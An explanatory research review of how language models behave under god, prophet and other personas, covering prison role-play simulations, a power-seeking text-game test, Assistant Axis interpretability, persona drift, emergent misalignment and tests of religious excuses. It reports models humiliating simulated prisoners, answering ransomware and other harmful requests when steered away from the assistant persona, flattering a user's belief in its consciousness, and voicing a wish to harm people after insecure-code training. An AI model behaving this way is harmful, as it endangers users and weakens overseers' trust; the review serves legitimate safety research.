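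Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right characters blamed the author most, and libertarian-left characters least. Social class had no statistically significant effect. This difference is relevant to authority because an upper-class character has higher status but no particular set of values, whereas an ideology is largely a set of values. However, having wealth and standing is different from claiming that one's word is final, and the six traits did not include religion.

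Liu and colleagues then paired characters who disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds. Authoritarian characters reached agreement less often and appealed more to credibility and authority, although every political group relied mainly on logical argument. A god persona might argue similarly, but these debates were between models, so they can't show whether the arguments would persuade a human user.

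Ratings shifted much more when the model was told to imagine being a party to the dispute. GPT-4o's average rating was 2.72 as an outside judge, 3.30 as the author and 1.82 as the author's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's averages were 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. In both models, the two sides' ratings were about 1.5 points apart on a 5-point scale, with each side blaming the other. Just reversing the order of the two options changed Llama 4's average rating by 0.34 points, so persona effects of that size may not mean much.

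This suggests that a model speaking as a god may take the god's side in disputes where the god has a stake. A god is an outside judge in a quarrel about a noisy neighbour, but is arguably the injured party if the user's brother has left the faith. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to do by giving the same persona disputes of both kinds.

### Guards, prisoners and a superintelligent player

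A god persona gives the model power over the person it is talking to, and the closest experiments on that kind of power simulate prisons. They are based on the 1971 Stanford Prison Experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. The researchers ended it early because guards were abusing prisoners. Critics have since questioned how the study was run and what it showed.

*Algorithmic Authority* (2026) describes the largest such simulation, with 34,560 episodes. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) played guards or prisoners with varied personalities over 14 simulated days. Human coders and a trained classifier rated the severity of each response from 0 to 10, with polite requests near the bottom and humiliation near the top. GPT-5.1 averaged 6.84 as a guard and 3.12 as a prisoner. Claude 4 Opus had the smallest gap, averaging 5.92 as a guard and 3.01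 as a prisoner.

The paper concludes that the role of guard makes models behave harshly, but its design can't show this. The scale describes guards' behaviour, such as threatening to take away yard time or put someone in isolation. Prisoners have no power to do either, so guards would score higher even if the role had no effect on the model's values. Guards and prisoners also faced different situations, and the system prompt told the models to stay in character. Every condition assigned a role, so the guards can't be compared with the model's default behaviour.

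The paper's exact figures are not safe to rely on either. It reports a gap of 2.89 standard deviations for GPT-5.1, but the means and standard deviations in its own results give about 3.4. It also dates its GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro runs to September 2025, although both models came out that November.

An older, smaller experiment better separates the role from the character. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had pairs of models play a guard and a prisoner who wanted either more yard time or to escape. The guard's prompt gave it an abusive personality, a respectful one, or none. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations with five models, but two of the models swapped roles or spoke out of turn too often to be usable, which left 993 conversations.

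An abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages in a conversation by 25 percentage points compared with a guard of unspecified personality, and a respectful guard lowered it by 12. The role was the same in all three cases, so the 37-point difference between the abusive and respectful guards came from the description of the character. Neither the prisoner's goal nor telling the models that researchers were watching made much difference to toxicity.

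But the role may matter too. Campedelli and colleagues found antisocial behaviour even when the prompt gave neither side a personality, and the guard was usually the more toxic of the two. The guard's power may explain this, or the word "guard" may suggest a brutal character, as "pirate" suggests a lawless one. The word "god" may also suggest a character. The study's models were small by 2026 standards, and software scored the toxicity.

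In a small test that took about four days, a researcher had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, play 30 text adventure games from the Machiavelli benchmark. The games award points for reaching goals, often by lying, stealing or betraying someone, and the benchmark counts the harm done along the way. One prompt told the model that it was superintelligent. A stronger version called it "omniscient", the closest any prompt in these experiments came to describing a god.

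Both versions produced slightly more power-seeking and unethical behaviour than the ordinary prompt, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each version was run only once per game. All three prompts told the model to maximise its points and never break character, so even the ordinary one encouraged ruthless play. The model also could not see its earlier moves, so it could not carry out long schemes. The test therefore gives little evidence in either direction. It also concerns intelligence rather than moral authority, since a prompt can say that a character reasons better than any human without saying that its moral judgements are right.

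### Authority or the character's known values?

So far, a character's values explain the shifts better than its authority does. Abusive and respectful guards behave very differently despite having the same power. Ideology changed how models assigned blame, while social class did not. The Christmas traditionalist has no authority over anyone, yet caused one of the largest shifts on the questionnaire.

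*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) gives more direct support. Researchers told models about a character's good or bad past deeds, then presented the same situation with the same options. The deeds shifted the choices of five models by a statistically significant amount, and good deeds tended to have a larger effect than bad ones. When the researchers attributed the deeds to somebody else, the effect shrank in four models, as expected if a model is inferring what this particular character would do. But somebody else's deeds still shifted the choices of three models, so part of the effect may come from the moral tone of the text, regardless of whom it describes. Both influences could affect a model prompted with a god persona and pages of scripture.

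Models also seem to play good characters more readily than bad ones. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that role-play became less faithful as characters became less moral, and that models had the most trouble portraying traits such as deceit and manipulation. Models with strong safety training had particular difficulty playing immoral characters. This could limit the harm from an openly wicked persona.

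A model that has learned to hold back when it plays villains might not hold back when the order to kill comes from a revered figure such as Krishna, whom the Gita presents as a wise and loving teacher. That would be consistent with what the Krishna bots said in 2023, though no experiment has tested it.

None of these studies changed a character's authority while keeping its values fixed, so authority could still have its own effect or strengthen the effect of values. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same harmful requests as it plays a merciful god and a wrathful one, each in an infallible version and a version that admits doubt. Values matter if the wrathful god endorses more harm in both versions, and authority matters if the infallible version of each god endorses more harm than the doubting one. An angel and a demon would also work, since both are supernatural but have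 opposed values.

A fair test would also have to separate religious identity from the values that come with it. *Beyond Creed* (2026), a study of training rather than prompting, shows one way to do this. It generated example replies to the same 100 harmful or manipulative requests under two system prompts. One gave the model a religious creed, and the other removed the creed and the religious self-description but kept the safety commitments closely matched. The same method would work for comparing a god persona with a secular one that has the same views on violence.

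## What happens inside a model when it takes on a prophet's voice?

When a model takes on a prophet's voice, its internal activity moves away from the default assistant's pattern by an amount researchers can measure. In the open models tested so far, characters further from the assistant tended to give more harmful answers, but equally distant characters could differ a good deal. Most of the evidence comes from *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which mapped hundreds of characters inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

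A language model processes text in a series of stages, called layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Anyone who downloads an open model can record these numbers and compare them across the different characters the model plays.

### From 275 characters to one axis

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help create 275 roles, ranging from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. They wrote five system prompts for each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They included a question about how the model views people who take credit for others' work, because a harsh character and a tactful one should answer it differently.

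A second model then sorted the answers by whether they were fully in character, partly in character (for instance, the model still called itself an AI) or not in character. For each role with at least ten usable answers, the researchers averaged the activations over all the words in those answers, usually at the model's middle layer. This average, called a role vector, is a list of numbers that represents the model's activity when it plays that role. Some roles had one vector for full role-play and another for partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

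The researchers next used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, consultants, reviewers and similar professionals were towards one end of this direction, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were towards the other. The default assistant was almost at the professional extreme, but it was somewhere in the middle on each of the next nine directions.

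This led Lu and colleagues to define the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average default-assistant activation − average role activation.

The second average includes only the fully in-character vectors. An activation's position along the axis is its dot product with the axis (the sum of the products of matching numbers), divided by the axis's length. The invented example below uses two numbers per activation instead of thousands.

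| Character | Activation | Position along the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (7, 7) | 9.8 |
| Consultant | (6, 6) | 8.4 |
| Angel | (0, 5) | 3 |
| Demon | (3, 1) | 3 |

The three roles average (3, 4), so the axis is (7, 7) − (3, 4) = (4, 3), with length 5. The angel's position is (0 × 4 + 5 × 3) ÷ 5 = 3, and the demon's is (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 3. They are equally far from the assistant along the axis, even though their activations are quite different.

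In the real models, the axis pointed in much the same direction as the main axis from the principal component analysis. On ordinary chat replies, all the persona directions together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the reply's topic and sentence structure.

### Prophets and mystical speech

The prophet is among the five roles at the end of Gemma's main direction farthest from the assistant, along with the bohemian, the trickster, the bard and the romantic. None of the other four is religious, so this end may have as much to do with being dramatic as with being holy. The main text gives this list for the chat version of Gemma, but an appendix gives it for the base model. The appendix's list for the chat version includes a hermit and a wraith but no prophet. The two versions had nearly identical vectors for each role, so the prophet is probably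 far from the assistant in both. It was not among the five most extreme roles in Qwen or Llama.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes. In the invented example, subtracting the axis once from the consultant's (6, 6) gives (2, 3), which is at position 3.4 on the axis. This is almost as far from the assistant as the angel is, even though no one asked the model to play an angel.

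The researchers gave the models 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, and steered them while asking questions like "Who are you?" When steered slightly away from the assistant, the models more often answered as if the role were their real identity. Qwen, playing a debugger, claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over ten years of experience. Stronger steering led to mystical, theatrical speech, especially in Llama and Gemma.

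When Gemma was asked to be a judge without steering, it introduced itself as an AI and warned that it could not give legal advice. With steering, it declared "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft" and dropped the warning. Llama, asked to be a discussion moderator, described itself as a guardian of the cosmos. Neither prompt mentioned religion, so some of the grandeur of a god chatbot may come from moving away from the assistant persona. But Lu and colleagues selected these examples and did not measure religious content. Their grading instructions put such responses in a category called "weird", described as theatrical, metaphorical or esoteric.

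Models seem to distinguish assistants from spiritual speakers before they learn to be assistants. Lu and colleagues used the axis from chat models to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant produced more therapists and consultants, and significantly fewer speakers with a spiritual or religious purpose. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a consultant and a holy man are different kinds of speaker, but that does not mean they had learned that holy men are more harmful.

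### The angel and the demon

To test for harm, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 openings. They recorded where the model's first answer fell on the axis. They then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack, which gave about 1.2 million combinations.

The further the model's first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often its next answer was harmful. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation between openings in how often harmful answers followed. First answers close to the assistant persona were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

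The angel and demon personas were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues concluded that moving away from the assistant persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable. The assistant habitually refuses to help with crimes, and a model that stays close to that persona keeps the habit even if the prompt gives it another job title. Further away, the habit weakens and the character's own values matter more, so a kind character may still refuse while a cruel one helps.

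A correlation between distance from the assistant persona and harmful answers doesn't show that distance causes them, because a cruel prompt might both move the model away from the assistant and make it more willing to help with a crime. Steering changes the model's position while keeping the prompt the same. On prompts designed to defeat safeguards, steering towards the assistant greatly reduced harmful answers and steering away increased them slightly, which supports the idea that distance has some effect of its own. The evidence that the character's values explain the rest is more limited because it depends heavily on one pair of characters, though it agrees with the persona experiments, in which abusive and respectful guards behaved very differently.

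The test also measured whether the model complied with harmful requests, not whether it endorsed harm. The grading instructions focused on whether an answer contained usable information, so the grader would probably have rated the Krishna bots' approval of killing as harmless. A model speaking as an angel might refuse to explain ransomware but still approve of holy violence, since angels in scripture are sometimes violent themselves. In the Second Book of Kings, for example, one kills 185,000 soldiers in a night.

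### Drifting away without a persona

A model can also move away from its assistant persona when nobody has assigned it another role, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four topics, each up to 15 turns long. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI.

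The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the model's position seems to depend more on the latest message than on a steady drift in one direction. Messages that moved models away included emotional confessions, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular voice, one of which asked for writing that "hints at spiritualism".

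A small experiment in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) supports this. In one conversation with Qwen 3 32B, the model's position while reading the user's words hardly depended on which persona it used in its replies. The persona appeared to be active only while the model was writing. If so, a model playing a god takes on the persona anew for each reply.

Drift can become dangerous even when the user doesn't request anything harmful. In one simulated conversation, Qwen began by hedging about whether it was conscious. The user kept insisting that it was, and later mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen's activations had moved far from the assistant persona, and it told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When the researchers replayed the conversation with a limit on how far the activations could move, Qwen answered with suitable caution.

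Drift could explain how ChatGPT came to act as a guru in The Atlantic's conversations about Molech. But nobody has published the activations from those conversations, and religion was not one of the four topics Lu and colleagues tested.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation for these results. In their persona selection model, the assistant is one of many characters that a language model can simulate. The language model learns these characters from its original training text, and further training selects and refines one of them. On this view, we can predict how the chatbot will behave by asking what sort of character the training has selected.

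The best evidence from Marks and colleagues comes from training that had surprisingly broad effects. After researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training makes a malicious character more probable. When the training prompts openly asked for insecure code, the wider effect disappeared, because writing it then suggested only that the character follows instructions. In another case, a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

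These examples involve training, but a prompt also gives a model evidence about who is speaking, as the name Krishna probably did for the Gita bots. If training on old bird names can lead a model to use an old map, speaking in a style full of "thou shalt" might lead it to express older moral views. No one has tested this with sacred personas.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea more directly. During training that makes models broadly malicious, researchers removed a set of persona directions that the model already had. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left them at 27.5%. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, so the removal may have just blocked learning. A different restriction reduced misalignment less and also made the model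 worse at depicting a bad author on request. The ability to portray bad characters may therefore be hard to separate from the tendency to behave like them.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is, and they describe several alternatives. The last column of the table below applies each one to a god persona.

| View | What controls the chatbot's behaviour | What it would mean for a god persona |
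|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The simulated character, since the underlying model has no aims of its own | The god's values, as the model understands them, predict its advice |
| Shoggoth (a monster from horror fiction) | The underlying model, which has its own aims and wears characters as masks | The god's values may fail to predict its advice |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters | An app trained to keep people talking might switch to whichever god does that best |
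| Actor | Another character who is playing the visible one | The assistant may be playing the god, and could break character |
| Narrative | The story that the model is telling | A tale of divine wrath may end in punishment, whatever the god is like at the start |

These views are hard to tell apart from ordinary behaviour alone, but *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the actor view. The study broke down the activations of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, into features, components that often correspond to a recognisable idea or habit. The model answered as itself, wrote stories, or played a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog. The characters it played kept many of the assistant's features, while characters in its stories had almost none. So "You are God" and "Write a story about God" may put a model into different states.

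A model playing a character may keep some of the assistant's habits without keeping its caution. One of the best-preserved features makes the model validate the user's feelings, and it was active in at least 99.5% of samples for all four characters. A god persona that kept this habit but lost the assistant's doubts would be a poor adviser for someone who feels called to violence. However, Danilov and colleagues did not test a sacred persona or measure harmful advice.

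They also found features that switch the model between commenting on a character and speaking as one. The clearest was active in 4.3% of the default assistant's answers, but in 23% when the user expressed stress. In some answers where it was active, the assistant became theatrical and added stage directions. Gemma switched at once, whereas Llama 3.1 8B shifted over several turns. This resembles persona drift, and it was found with a different method and in different models.

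The persona selection model may also become less accurate as training changes. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay on the risks of superintelligent AI, accepts it as roughly true for now but objects that much of a reasoning model's work has little to do with character. Such a model may produce several answers and choose the best. A persona can affect which answers it produces and which one it chooses, but heavy training on maths and programming also shapes the process. Marks and colleagues agree that much more training could make their persona selection model less accurate, although they saw no sign of this in 2025.

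### Other languages and other models

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the measurement in Qwen3-32B with 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two runs of their own method matched each other about as closely, so the English result is reliable for this model.

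The axis differed much more in the other 30 languages tested. Its similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 in Spanish to 0.378 in Swahili. In languages with less text online, the default assistant also started further from the assistant end of the English axis, so a god persona might displace it more easily in Swahili than in English. But Qwen was also worse at playing roles in these languages, staying fully in character in 38% of answers, compared with 82% in languages with plenty of text. Testing a religious chatbot only in English could therefore overestimate or underestimate how far its persona displaces the assistant in other languages.

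A single straight axis is also a simplification. *PersonaManifold* (2026) found that personas lie on a curved surface, so the straight-line distance between two of them can mislead. In three models, distance along the surface predicted which personas behave alike better than straight-line distance did, by 5 to 6 percentage points. The angel and the demon may be equally far from the assistant on the axis but not along the surface, which would weaken the comparison between them.

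Steering towards the same role can have opposite effects in different models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested role vectors as a way to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Steering towards a scientist reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but reducing it in Qwen required steering away from the scientist. A prophet vector that made Gemma more dogmatic might make Qwen less so.

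None of the models that Lu and colleagues studied was a frontier model, even in January 2026. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers switched off its thinking mode. Yoo and colleagues and Danilov and colleagues also used open models, because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed ones. The main direction was very similar in models from three companies, so current frontier models may well have something like it. The correlations with harm are much less likely to hold in those models, because they depend on how firmly each company has trained its model to refuse.

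Some evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the assistant's values can influence text that isn't in the assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues had the model continue an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless task and a request to help poison a city's water. It made the coin land on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning 1%. When they gave it the start of a recipe for a biological weapon, with no chat format, it always changed the subject. A god persona on a model like this might refuse to help with an attack even if it were very different from the assistant. It is less clear whether it would also refuse to call a killing righteous, because those tests involved extreme requests for practical help.

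## Does citing God or a spiritual teacher make an act or a claim more acceptable to a model?

A user can cite sacred authority without asking the model to play a role, by writing that God commanded an act or that a spiritual teacher vouches for a claim. In 2023, such reasons led GPT-3.5 to approve of more immoral acts but hardly affected GPT-4. Later models rated a spiritual leader as more credible than a scientist, but mostly on statements that sounded spiritual.

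### Divine command theory and the Euthyphro question

Divine command theory is the view that acts are right or wrong because God commands or forbids them. The best-known objection to it comes from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates meets a man who is prosecuting his own father for murdering a servant. The man thinks his family misunderstands how the gods see the matter. Socrates asks him whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

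The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory* restates the question for a single God, asking whether God commands an act because it is right or whether it is right because God commands it. If God's command makes an act right, hurting people for fun would be a duty if God commanded it. If the act is already right, God recognises morality but doesn't create it, which contradicts the main claim of divine command theory.

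A god persona can run into the same problem. Suppose a system prompt reads "You are God, and whatever you command is right", and a user asks whether to lock his brother in a room until he repents. In character, the model can reason like this:

1. Whatever God commands is right.
2. I am God.
3. I command you to lock the door.
4. So locking the door is right.

This argument supports letting the brother go as well as it supports killing him, because it contains nothing specific to him. The prompt can therefore justify any answer without helping the model choose one. The choice has to come from something else, such as scripture, the model's training or the user's apparent wishes. In the last case, the model repeats the user's own idea to him as a divine command.

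Defenders of the theory reply that a good God would not command cruelty. The philosopher Robert Adams defines wrongness as going against the commands of a loving God. Philip Quinn argues that God is essentially just, so God could never order someone to torture a child to death. *Euthyphro Dilemma*, a survey of the debate, describes something of a consensus among defenders on this reply. The medieval theologian William of Ockham instead accepted that theft and adultery would be duties if God commanded them, although Adams points out that Ockham meant this only as a logical possibility.

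For the reply to work, God's goodness has to mean more than obeying God's own orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) explains that many defenders therefore apply the theory only to obligations. Love and justice are then good whether or not God commands them, and they give God reasons to command one thing rather than another. But if so much of morality doesn't depend on commands, it is less clear why obligation should. Some critics also object that the theory still implies "if God commanded torture, torture would be obligatory", even if God could never command it.

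Even if this reply works as a defence of God, it does not protect a chatbot. It assumes that the commander is good by nature, and telling a model only "You are God" does not guarantee that. A developer could follow Adams's theory rather than Ockham's and add that this god is loving and never commands cruelty. That would make the system prompt safer by giving the model a reason to refuse without leaving the role.

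### Abraham and the voice

The binding of Isaac is the standard test case for divine commands. In Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son, and Abraham ties Isaac to an altar and picks up the knife before God stops him. In the Koran, Abraham sees the sacrifice in a dream and asks his son (Ishmael, according to most interpreters) what he thinks, and the son agrees. Judaism, Christianity and Islam all praise Abraham for his obedience.

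Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused to sacrifice Isaac. In a 1798 passage that Sefaria's *The Ethical Significance of the Akedah* reproduces, Kant wrote that Abraham should have answered, "That I ought not kill my good child is quite certain," and added that he could never be equally certain the voice was God's. Kant argued that although people can never know that a voice is God's, they can sometimes know that it isn't, because a voice that commands something immoral cannot be God's.

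Palmquist and Rudisill (2009), in *Three Perspectives on Abraham's Defense against Kant's Charge of Immoral Conduct*, use railway tracks to illustrate why a person who meets something far greater than human cannot tell whether it is infinite. Someone standing between the rails cannot see whether they run for a thousand miles or for ever. Palmquist and Rudisill defend Abraham in an imaginary court run on Kant's principles and think Kant may have been unfair to the scriptural evidence, but they accept that "God told me to do it" is no defence in that court. Søren Kierkegaard, by contrast, explored the idea that a duty to God could suspend ordinary ethics.

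Kant's rule also applies to models. If an act is immoral, a user's claim that God permitted or commanded it should not change the model's verdict.

### Immoral acts with a religious reason attached

Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023), in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, tested a similar question on five models in September 2023. They took acts that people had rated in an earlier study, sorted them into immoral and "grey" ones, and had GPT-4 write more of each kind. They then asked the models whether each act was morally acceptable, first with no reason given for the act and then with one, such as organising animal fights "because of a divine command".

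The reasons came from three short lists. The Abrahamic list, meant to represent Judaism, Christianity and Islam, contained a divine command, obedience to God's teachings, and duty to God and fellow humans. The Western list contained personal freedom, good outcomes and overall well-being, and the spiritual list contained enlightenment, harmony with nature and the interconnectedness of life. In each prompt, Kucuk and Kocyigit told the model that it was a moral philosopher and asked for a few sentences of reasoning followed by a yes or no. They counted how many more times a model answered yes with a reason attached than without one, and combined five runs.

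Abrahamic reasons increased approvals most for GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5-Instruct. Llama-2-13b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct were more susceptible to Western reasons. GPT-4's answers hardly changed with any of the reasons, and spiritual reasons had little effect on any model.

Kucuk and Kocyigit suspect "over-alignment", meaning that training GPT-3.5 to respect religion may have led it to excuse whatever somebody calls a religious act. Their evidence is that Mistral, which its developer released without safeguards, did not share this weakness. They admit that this is speculation, and their own results give reasons to doubt it. Llama-2-13b-chat also had safety training, but it responded to Western reasons instead. GPT-4 came from the same company as GPT-3.5 and resisted both kinds of reasons. If respect for religion was the cause, it must have been something particular to how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

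The reasons are also hard to compare. Adding "because of a divine command" doesn't change the facts of an act, but adding "to minimise harm" may. For example, another question in the test was about abandoning children at hospitals, which a parent might do to keep a baby safe or for convenience. So Llama's approvals may sometimes have been reasonable. One of the three Abrahamic reasons mentions duty to other people as well as to God, and the published results combine all three, so they don't show the effect of the divine command alone.

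There was also no meaningless reason for comparison, such as "because it is Tuesday", and some models might say yes more often after any justification. A model playing a moral philosopher might also mean that the act is acceptable *if* divine command theory is true, which describes the theory without approving of animal fights. Since the model could only answer yes or no, its conditional answer would count as an endorsement.

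GPT-3.5 generally did not reason from religion. In a separate experiment, Kucuk and Kocyigit gave the models 100 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to protect a friend's health, and asked which moral principles their advice was based on. The models chose Western principles about 75% of the time, though only 8 of the 23 principles listed in most versions of the test were Western. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites the study as showing that models lean disproportionately on Abrahamic traditions, which is nearly the opposite of this result. A later benchmark, *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026), agrees with the result more closely. It found that models recognise religion in abstract questions about existence but underuse it in advice on grief, relationships and everyday moral choices. A model that seldom mentions God on its own can therefore still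 defer to a user who does.

### Newer models and other excuses

Nobody appears to have repeated the divine-command test on newer models, so the GPT-3.5 result is mainly of historical interest. Related experiments suggest that newer models still respond to excuses, but the experiments don't show whether religious excuses work better than others.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) made small changes to stories in which a narrator wants to know who was in the wrong. Changes that favoured the narrator, such as an added self-justification or a remark that other people agreed, flipped 9% to 11% of four models' verdicts. Changes that made the narrator look worse flipped 10% to 12%, and telling the story from another perspective flipped more than 20%. If other people's agreement can change a verdict, "God told me to" may well do so too, but it would have to flip more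 than 9% to 11% of verdicts to show that citing God has an effect beyond that of other favourable changes.

GPT-4 may have been steadier than GPT-3.5 because it is more capable. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) added emotional framing to moral questions for seven models. The models judged acts more acceptable when the added emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative. The framing reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no judgements, and less capable models shifted more. If so, GPT-3.5 was less steady partly because it was more easily swayed by irrelevant framing in general.

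### The physicist and the spiritual leader

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Ruijia Guan of Stanford University tested whether six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, believe sacred speakers. This is a separate question from whether models accept religious excuses.

Guan's first study used two vague New-Age statements, one of which ends "It is in refining that we are guided." The prompt attributed each statement either to a particle physicist or to a spiritual leader, and the model rated its credibility from 1 to 7. Guan also wrote two equally meaningless physics versions with the same sentence structure, including lines like "It is in quantizing that we are constrained." Each model answered both as itself and as 301 real survey participants, whose country and religious views the prompt described. Six models answering in two ways made 12 conditions.

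The table gives the scientist's average rating minus the spiritual leader's, so a negative number means the model rated the spiritual leader as more credible.

| Model | New-Age wording, as a participant | New-Age wording, as itself | Physics wording, as a participant | Physics wording, as itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.33 | −1.02 | +1.36 | +0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.32 | −0.53 | +0.64 | 0.00 |
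| GPT-5 | −0.84 | −0.92 | +0.33 | +0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.02 | −1.09 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.05 | −4.60 | +1.30 | +0.53 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.42 | −3.92 | +1.61 | −0.46 |

With the New-Age wording, the spiritual leader was more credible than the scientist in 10 of the 12 conditions and about equally credible in the other two. People in the original survey had preferred the scientist. With the physics wording, the scientist was more credible in 10 conditions.

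Most of that reversal came from the spiritual leader losing credibility. His rating fell by between 0.40 and 4.60 points when he used the vocabulary of physics, while the scientist's never rose by more than 0.89. The size of his loss implies that his authority depended on the subject.

The study used only two statements of each kind, so other wording might give different results. The two largest gaps are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Qwen and Llama, when answering as themselves, gave the scientist's New-Age statements the lowest possible rating every time. Repeating the same few prompts 301 times shows that a model is consistent, but not that the result would hold for a third statement.

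### When the expert says "it's a mystery"

In Guan's second study, models played survey participants who held a religious or scientific belief without knowing how the thing they believed in worked. They rated their confidence in the belief from 1 to 7. They then imagined that a trusted expert who shared the belief was asked how and why this thing happens and replied "It's a mystery" or "It's unknown", and they rated their confidence again.

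When an expert answered "It's a mystery", the models' confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points, depending on the model. Their confidence in religious beliefs barely changed (−0.25 to +0.09), whereas human participants had lost some confidence in both. The answer "It's unknown" lowered confidence in religious beliefs a little more, by 0.12 to 0.63 points. In a control with three of the models, simply asking for the rating again changed it by no more than 0.13 points, so the expert's answer caused the larger drops.

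Guan offers two possible explanations. Religious writers often treat mystery as fitting, while scientific writers treat it as a gap to fill, and a model may have learned both patterns from its training text. Alternatively, developers may have trained their assistants to be respectful about faith, which is close to Kucuk and Kocyigit's explanation for GPT-3.5. But the models did not generally avoid doubting religion. When they answered as themselves, their confidence started at only 2.10 to 3.38 for religious beliefs, compared with 5.48 to 6.07 for scientific ones. That left confidence in religious beliefs little room to fall, so changes in these answers reveal less.

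When the same models played the participants, their initial scores for religious beliefs ranged from 5.08 to 5.49. The assigned character changed how much belief the models professed, and their professed belief hardly fell when an expert failed to explain it. Most of the participants were Christian Americans, and models playing people of other faiths might respond differently.

### A good forecaster and a river spirit

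The third study replaced religious titles with a track record. The prompts described Harrow, an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the state of the river each week. According to a log, one had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. One of them then gave an explanation for a local event. For example, he said that the summer fever had started in the goat pens, or that the spirits of the burial ground had sent it. The study used eight such pairs of explanations, and the models rated how likely each explanation was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100.

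To measure how much the track record mattered, Guan subtracted one rating from another:

source contrast = rating when the better forecaster makes the claim − rating when the worse one makes it.

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Spiritual causes, in a village where spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 6.3 |
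| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

In every model except Llama, a good record made the forecaster much more believable about goat pens but hardly more believable about spirits. This may be because the models gave spiritual explanations only 0 to 7 points out of 100 when nobody endorsed them, and a forecaster's word may not be enough to raise such a low score much.

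For the table's last column, the system prompt told the model that it had lived in Harrow all its life and that everyone there knew the spirits were real. Spiritual explanations then started at 26 to 63 points. The track record still mattered far more for natural causes than for spiritual ones in Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5, and somewhat more in DeepSeek. In Qwen the difference disappeared, so its earlier result was probably due to the low starting point.

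Claiming a supernatural source did not help the forecaster either. In some prompts about the ordinary version of the village, he got his forecasts from a river spirit, and in others he read a marked post in the water. Crediting the spirit reduced the contrast on natural causes by about 5 to 18 points in every model. It also reduced the contrast on spiritual causes in five of the six models, but raised it by 1.1 points in Qwen. Part of the drop was a general distrust of methods that nobody can check, because in Haiku and Qwen a forecaster who relied on "an intuitive sense" of the river lost at least as much credibility as one who relied on a spirit.

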